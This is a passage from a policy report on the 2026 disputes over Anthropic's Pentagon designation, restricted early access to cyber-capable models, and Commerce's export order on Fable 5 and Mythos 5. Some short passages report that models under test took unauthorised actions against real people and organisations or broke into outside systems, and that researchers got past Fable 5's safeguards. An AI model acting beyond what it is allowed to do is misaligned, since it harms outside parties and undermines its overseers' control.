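The dissent gives the more natural reading of a law about supply chain security. Sabotage is dangerous mainly because the buyer does not know about it. A buyer who has read a restriction in a contract can plan around it or choose another product. The majority's best reply is that even a disclosed restriction can be uncertain in practice, as the disagreement over the overseas operation showed. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also sides with Henderson, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary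 when Congress's words pointed to other threats.

### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two statutes. Challenges under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit, but section 3252 of title 10 has no such requirement. Anthropic sued in San Francisco, where it is based, on the same day it filed its petition in Washington. Michael accused the company of shopping for a friendly court and called the Washington case the more important one. The accusation is weak, because a company may normally sue where it is based, and Anthropic had no choice of court for the section 4713 exclusion.

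| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on all claims but one | 25 September: the Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |
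| Further review | The government appealed against the March order on 2 April | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin considered Hegseth's designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and the announced ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record for these measures as "slim". Lin concluded that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation resting on an "empty invocation of national security". Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority.

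The two courts' rulings can be only partly reconciled. Lin had to judge both the removal of Claude from military systems and a ban on all business with Anthropic, which is much harder to defend. But Hegseth made both designations at about the same time and over the same dispute, and the judges disagreed about the motive. They also differed in how far they trusted the government. In April the D.C. Circuit had weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war.

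Lin's judgment does not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because the section 4713 exclusion is enough to keep it out. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

### Could the Pentagon have bought elsewhere?

The strongest case for the Pentagon applies even if Anthropic acted in good faith. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when a company supplies AI that missions depend on and keeps control over its lawful military uses. (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to Trump.) An officer in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask a company how it interprets a clause. Elected leaders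 are also answerable for military decisions in a way that company executives are not. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon. In NSPM-11, Trump later made supplier control a concern for all the national security agencies.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans on a mass scale, as Lin recounted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. A manufacturer often knows the limits of its product better than the customer does, and can act on that knowledge by restricting the product's use. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, since a model that misidentifies a target could kill the wrong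 people. It is weaker for surveillance, because a model may be fully capable of searching Americans' records, in which case the objection is mainly moral and political.

The Pentagon said it would use Claude only in lawful ways. If so, a ban on unlawful surveillance would not have restricted it, and the disagreement was over legal surveillance that AI makes far more intrusive. Seventeen former national security officials complained in a court brief that the Pentagon had never explained why it needed to be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan, though its best-known members, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, all served Democratic presidents. The Pentagon could reply that it objected in principle to a supplier's veto and had no particular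 use in mind.

Neither argument explains why the Pentagon had to exclude Anthropic. If Claude's restrictions made it unsuitable, the Pentagon could have bought other models, and it already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. But none of the three had a model ready for classified work, so for some months Anthropic had considerable bargaining power over a customer at war. Excluding Anthropic did not shorten the wait for replacements, because the Pentagon still had to install and approve them. The exclusion's main additional effects were to keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon and to make an example of the company.

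The former officials relied more on the timing. They called the official reasons a pretext because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it produced any formal justification. This sequence is well documented and suggests that the decision came before the justification. It does not prove that the concern about refusals was false, since Axios had reported that concern almost two weeks earlier.

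### How far the ruling reaches

Contractors have two separate worries: what they may still do with Claude, and whether the Pentagon could do the same to them.

Hegseth's original announcement would have barred them from all dealings with Anthropic. In the California case, the Justice Department retreated from this. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told the court that:

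- contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies;
- the designation did not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project;
- a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately forbade it.

These assurances concerned section 3252, the statute in the California case, so contractors cannot safely rely on them under section 4713. The text of section 4713 also covers only work for the agency, but the D.C. Circuit referred broadly to contractors integrating Claude into the Pentagon's information systems. It is unclear whether this includes software that Claude helped to write. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products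 entirely. Stopping entirely goes further than the law seems to require, but a company with large Pentagon contracts may find it simpler than keeping two sets of tools.

The second worry is the precedent, because many software companies restrict how customers use their products and the majority's definition could apply to any of them. It would certainly cover the suppliers that replaced Anthropic, since OpenAI has said its military models have their own safeguards and every language model is somewhat unpredictable. These suppliers differ from Anthropic in that Hegseth has not found them to be a risk. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

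"Virtually unchecked" is a little too strong, because a future secretary would still have to make the written findings, and a court could treat the refusals and the overseas dispute as particular to Anthropic. But these checks are weak if judges defer on both the risk and the alternatives. The former officials noted that no other court can review exclusions under section 4713, so the ruling applies across the country. Its most likely effect may be on how companies negotiate. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors will be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public.

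Industry has largely sided with Anthropic. TechNet (2026), CCIA and two other trade associations filed a joint brief for the company, one of 15 supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. Only Thayer filed one for the Pentagon. The filings show that the concern is widely shared, though many of these groups have members who would benefit from stronger protection for suppliers.

Anthropic has asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on, and full-court rehearings are rare. The case was still pending in mid-November, and the court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December.

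## Early access for government and critical infrastructure

In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not think was safe to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or defend important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. At first Anthropic decided who got the model, but by the end of June the government was helping to decide who could use a competitor's new models.

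### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the limited release on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), naming eleven partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other, unnamed organisations also received access. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but it seems to have chosen the partners itself. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

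Nearly all the named partners are very large companies. This has a practical reason: when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update gets the fix, including small hospitals. The drawback is that some of the world's richest companies also got the best coding model months before their smaller competitors, although Anthropic provided it for defensive work.

Mythos Preview soon found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them publicly.

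On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These are Anthropic's figures, and it has an interest in making Mythos Preview look impressive. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks.

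Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of what happens after a model finds a flaw.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
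| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but more than a third of the flaws people checked were less serious than it had estimated, or not real. Fixing flaws was the bigger problem. Serious ones took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The count of 75 fixes is probably too low, because some developers fix flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent, but finding flaws had still clearly become much easier than fixing them.

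### Which agencies had Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Two unnamed sources said the agency was using the model, and one said use was spreading within the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Later reports that parts of the NSA had temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a successor, make the claim about the NSA much more credible, but the claim of wider Pentagon use still depends on one source.

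The NSA was therefore very probably using an Anthropic model while the Pentagon was removing the company's products. The Pentagon had allowed 180 days for the removal, so some continued use of existing tools was to be expected, but Mythos Preview was a new model. As Axios pointed out, the government was then arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the NSA used the model as other organisations mostly did, to look for flaws in their own systems. A refusal is less serious during such a search, where it delays the work, than during a military operation, where it could get people killed. But nobody has said publicly what the NSA did with the model, and an agency that spies on foreign networks could also use it to find flaws that let it break into them.

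British intelligence had access too, through the AI Security Institute. There seems to be no public confirmation that CISA had the model in April. Amodei met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April. Sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

Mythos was available only to selected organisations, but unauthorised users gained access through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.

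NIST's May agreements also let its testing centre examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026)). Officials learn from this testing what a model can do, but defenders do not get a copy to work with.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after postponing an earlier version that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The signed version allows up to 30 days, which Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) described as a lighter touch. The order's text in the Federal Register leaves many details to officials.

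| Subject | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | Within 60 days, officials develop a secret test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold | Dangers other than cyberattacks |
| Designation | The NSA director decides which models pass, after consulting other officials | Any way to appeal; developers see assessments only "as appropriate" |
| Government access | A developer may give the government a covered frontier model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it | How long those partners have it before the public |
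| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Who qualifies, and who prevails in a disagreement |
| Clearinghouse | Treasury forms it within 30 days, with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | Funding |
| Small operators | CISA helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate" | Who pays, and when a model is appropriate |
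| Licensing | Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance | Powers that agencies have under other laws |

Under the order, the 30 days come before trusted partners receive the model. News reports often describe them as a delay before public release, but the public may have to wait much longer. If officials took the full 30 days, other defenders, such as power companies, would get the model a month later than they could have, even though the order is meant partly to protect them.

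The bar on licensing only prevents officials from interpreting one section of the order as giving them a licensing power. Another section preserves agencies' existing authority, so Commerce could still use export controls, as it did against two Anthropic models later in June.

The clearinghouse is the part of the order that best fits Project Glasswing's findings. Its members are supposed to stop organisations from duplicating one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. That could help overworked maintainers a great deal. Treasury had to form it by 2 July, but there seem to be no public figures on how many flaws it has handled.

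Companies have reasons to be careful about joining. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a court could later order the disclosure of what companies share, and advised them to check that an existing law on sharing cybersecurity information would protect them. The Congressional Research Service added that a large federal store of flaws and details about models would attract attackers. The NSA is also a member, and because it spies on foreign computers, it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unpatched. There is no evidence that it has held back a patch, but the order has no rule for resolving conflicts between spying and fixing flaws.

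### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the new system was ready, the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced them on 26 June: Sol, the company's most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI released them first to "a small group of trusted partners" and planned to make them generally available within weeks.

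*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a single source who said the request came from the White House offices for cyber and for science and technology. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models (TechSpot, citing The Information).

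It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. An Associated Press report in The Journal, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, described them as approved by the administration. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's wording is compatible with these reports, which make it likely that officials had at least a veto. That would give them more power than the order does, since the order provides for joint selection.

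OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and network defenders. The company judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it did not reach the highest level of cyber risk on the company's scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

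But OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting flaws, while producing only about a third as much output. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so the government had a reasonable basis for asking OpenAI to wait. The main problem was that the classified threshold was not due until August, so the procedure gave OpenAI no settled standard to meet and officials no deadline for finishing.

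### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the voluntary framework by 3 August, two days after the deadline (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day they went through it at the White House with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House refused to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

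What is known of its contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or were told about the meeting. The fullest account is by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a risk to national security. One source said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
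- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and should wait until it is nearly ready to launch.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The models stay in high-security environments that keep detailed records of access.
- The list of trusted partners is secret.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious restriction because AI companies use their unreleased models for research. The wording could also refer to government employees, since the June order requires protection against insiders who might steal a model.

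The demand for secure environments is well founded, because testing a powerful model before release can cause harm if the reviewers do not contain it. In July, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites two attendees who said the government would not ask for voluntary tests of these models for now. This is a large gap, because some of the models that most worry Washington are open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary American scheme could hardly compel those companies to take part, but officials could download and test their models anyway.

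Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, shares the lead with Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so "finalised" may overstate how settled the details were.

### What hospitals, banks and utilities received

The best evidence that critical infrastructure has received advanced models comes from Anthropic rather than the government. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others before the expansion, but did not say whether officials chose any of the partners.

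These partners were larger than the small operators named in the order. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which would be true of practically no rural hospital or community bank. Many of the new partners supplied software to other organisations. A small hospital could therefore benefit without using the model itself, if its supplier finds the flaw and the hospital installs the update.

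This indirect route is probably more useful. A rural hospital with two computer technicians has little use for a model that finds thousands of flaws in software they cannot change. The hospital needs updates that work and someone to install them without interrupting care. The exceptions are small operators that write their own software and local utilities that run old control systems whose makers no longer supply patches.

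Banks have the clearest reported benefit. Mythos Preview helped one unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. JPMorganChase, the only bank named at the launch, is the largest in the United States, so its access is not evidence about access for community banks.

There seems to be no public record of a rural hospital, community bank or local utility receiving a covered frontier model through CISA. Under the order, CISA was to act through guidance and binding directives, but those directives bind only civilian federal agencies. The order also provided no new money. CISA may have helped small operators get ordinary security tools, which would satisfy the order's text.

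### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with industry (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but the new name does not by itself change who gets a model first.

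The agreement is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported. The companies promised to:

- adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what their models can do and how well they follow human intentions;
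- give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems;
- have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of the board to examine the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a means of enforcement. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left questions unanswered.

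The accord could make early access safer. Several companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and better controls would reduce that risk before a model is released. But none of the four promises covers the choice of trusted partners, and all of them bind the companies, not the officials who review their models.

### Does a head start help defenders?

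The argument for giving defenders a model first is that attackers can use it faster. Finding a flaw and exploiting it require much the same skills, so a model that is good at one will usually be good at the other. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit a flaw at once, while defenders have to write, test and install a patch. The independent developer Simon Willison found this argument for Anthropic's restriction convincing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

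The value of early access for defenders depends partly on how soon another company releases a similar model. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced Sol 24 days later, and it matched Mythos Preview on one test. That is only one company and one test, but defenders cannot count on a six-month head start.

The value of early access also depends on how fast recipients can patch their software. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model that was less capable than Mythos Preview and already on public sale. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The figures are not directly comparable because the first includes less serious flaws. But the customers had their own staff to repair their code,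 which suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs is now a bigger obstacle than a lack of access to the best model.

OpenAI is right that restrictions also hurt defenders. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. A short restriction that covers the most widely used software is easy to defend. The longer it lasts, the more the number of defenders without the model matters, particularly once attackers have an alternative.

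### Secret selection and the pressure to take part

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

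Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. Attackers could also use a public list of trusted partners to choose whose accounts to steal. These reasons don't apply to the rules for becoming a trusted partner, which officials could publish without naming anyone.

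The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that research centres working for the government check the NSA's assessments. The federation objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The proposed research centres have suitable staff and secure buildings, and do not depend on money from AI companies. But many depend on the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

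Critics also argue that the system favours large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The big companies know the rules and can prepare for them. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. But a company outside the framework avoids the review and can release its model sooner. There is little evidence yet about which effect is larger.

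Trusted partners have a clearer advantage, because a security company that gets a model months before its competitors can improve its products in the meantime. Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system for this reason. Anthropic has since made its process more open. On 6 October it introduced three levels of access to its cyber capabilities that security teams can apply for, and moved the existing Glasswing members to one of them. Applicants no longer need an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

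The most serious objection is that companies cannot refuse in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Chinese outlet that a company would have no room to decline once the White House saw a model as a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray predicted more mildly that a voluntary scheme with wide participation tends to become an expected standard.

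GPT-5.6 is the best test so far of whether a developer can freely refuse a government request. OpenAI described its decision to agree as voluntary, in contrast to the export order on Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). That is legally accurate, because the government asked OpenAI but did not order it to comply. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to take its models offline, and it was seeking more work from the Pentagon. A company in that position has strong reasons to agree to a request it dislikes. One case cannot show what would happen to a company that refused, and no developer is publicly known to have refused.

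Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency whose decisions the public can question. A law could make participation compulsory, but it could also set limits the present system lacks, such as a fixed deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Open rules might be less burdensome than a secret voluntary scheme for a developer that already feels unable to refuse.

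## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on early access, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on two models that Anthropic had just released. Trump's order had not created any such requirement for new models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed permission to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

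### The three letters

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards and access. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

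The first letter arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence "until further notice" before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

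Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had heard only verbal evidence. It shut both models down that evening and left its older ones running, including Claude Opus 4.8. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did draw attention to the order, but Anthropic had few alternatives because it had very little time and no way of checking nationality.

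Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This sequence makes some sense because officials could vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

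Commerce dropped the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick announced the change on X, and Anthropic confirmed it. Fable 5 returned the next day. The first letter was to stay in force until another letter revised or rescinded it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so there was presumably a third letter, though its text does not seem to be public.

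### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a regulation and a statute, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The statute is part of a two-step procedure. First, Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security", in a process that must include a public comment period. Commerce then controls exports of those technologies, and may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

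The statute therefore plainly allows a letter to a single company, but it is much less clear that it allows one before the agencies have completed the first step. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They also asked eleven other questions about his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order.

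Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. His explanation holds under the regulation, which does not mention other agencies, but under the statute it holds only if the agencies had already identified models like these. Kessler is not reported to have said that they had.

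The regulation is section 744.22(b) of the export rules, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. These countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those in two further groups, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. A military-intelligence use supports such an organisation by developing, making, running or repairing weapons and other listed military items.

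Lutnick applied this rule to every country. His best argument is that the rule covers diversion as well as direct exports, and someone in Toronto with an account could pass a model's answers to anyone. But that is true of almost any online service, and if that risk were enough to apply the rule, the list of countries would hardly limit anything. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

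The requirement's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the secretary to consider restricted countries and likely users when choosing how strict a control should be. Treating Canada like Russia shows little sign of that consideration. Because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, a hospital in an allied country asking for access would have expected a refusal, based on the rule's text.

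### Whether access to a model is an export

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and receive an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Possible export | Argument for control | Main weakness |
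|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself, and a foreign employee who handles them receives it | Ordinary customers never receive them |
| The answers | An answer could contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks | The letter named two models, and no particular answers or controlled items |
| Use of the running model | A foreign user gets the benefit of the model without the weights, and could train a copy on its answers | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service |

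The order could reach customers only under the third theory, and Commerce's own past guidance is the main obstacle to that theory. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the kind it issues to answer companies' questions about the rules, BIS said that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. As DeButts (2014) summarised the opinion, the provider does not have to police what customers do on its servers but remains responsible for what it actually knows. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud provider needs no deemed export licences for the foreign IT administrators who maintain its systems.

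The 2014 BIS opinion is the closest to the Fable 5 case, since it concerned programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. Mayer Brown takes the three opinions together to mean that remote access is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June.

The opinions leave Commerce some room to change its reading. The 2011 opinion did not address releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals other than administrators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) pointed out. BIS also wrote all three opinions long before anyone could rent a program that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly any human expert, and it could reasonably decide that such a service needs different treatment. But companies had built their businesses on the old reading, so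 Commerce should have explained the change, and Lutnick apparently made no attempt to do so in his letter.

Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release because it lets a foreign developer copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* convincingly answers this by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run. Releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. BIS also said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

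American sanctions law has a list of exceptions that protects the free flow of "informational materials", and section 4817 forbids Commerce to control technology covered by that list. The essay is less reliable here because it treats this protection as missing from export control law. An answer from Fable 5 is arguably information of this kind, so the protection may be a stronger objection to the statutory ground than the essay suggests.

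In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend Commerce's export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The bill was still pending when Lutnick acted. Mayer Brown sees it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That is a fair reading, but the bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt.

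The order was probably most defensible when applied to the foreign researchers at Anthropic who handle model weights, and least defensible when applied to foreign customers. This is nearly the opposite of what the government wanted. Rozenshtein noted that the researchers barred from the models could include some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### A Canadian employee of an American bank

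Suppose a Canadian citizen works on software security for a US bank that had access to both models. If the employee works in Toronto, their access counts as an ordinary export under Commerce's theory. If they work in New York on a temporary visa, it counts as a deemed export to Canada. If they are a US permanent resident, they are not a "foreign person" under the rules, and the order did not cover them.

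| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
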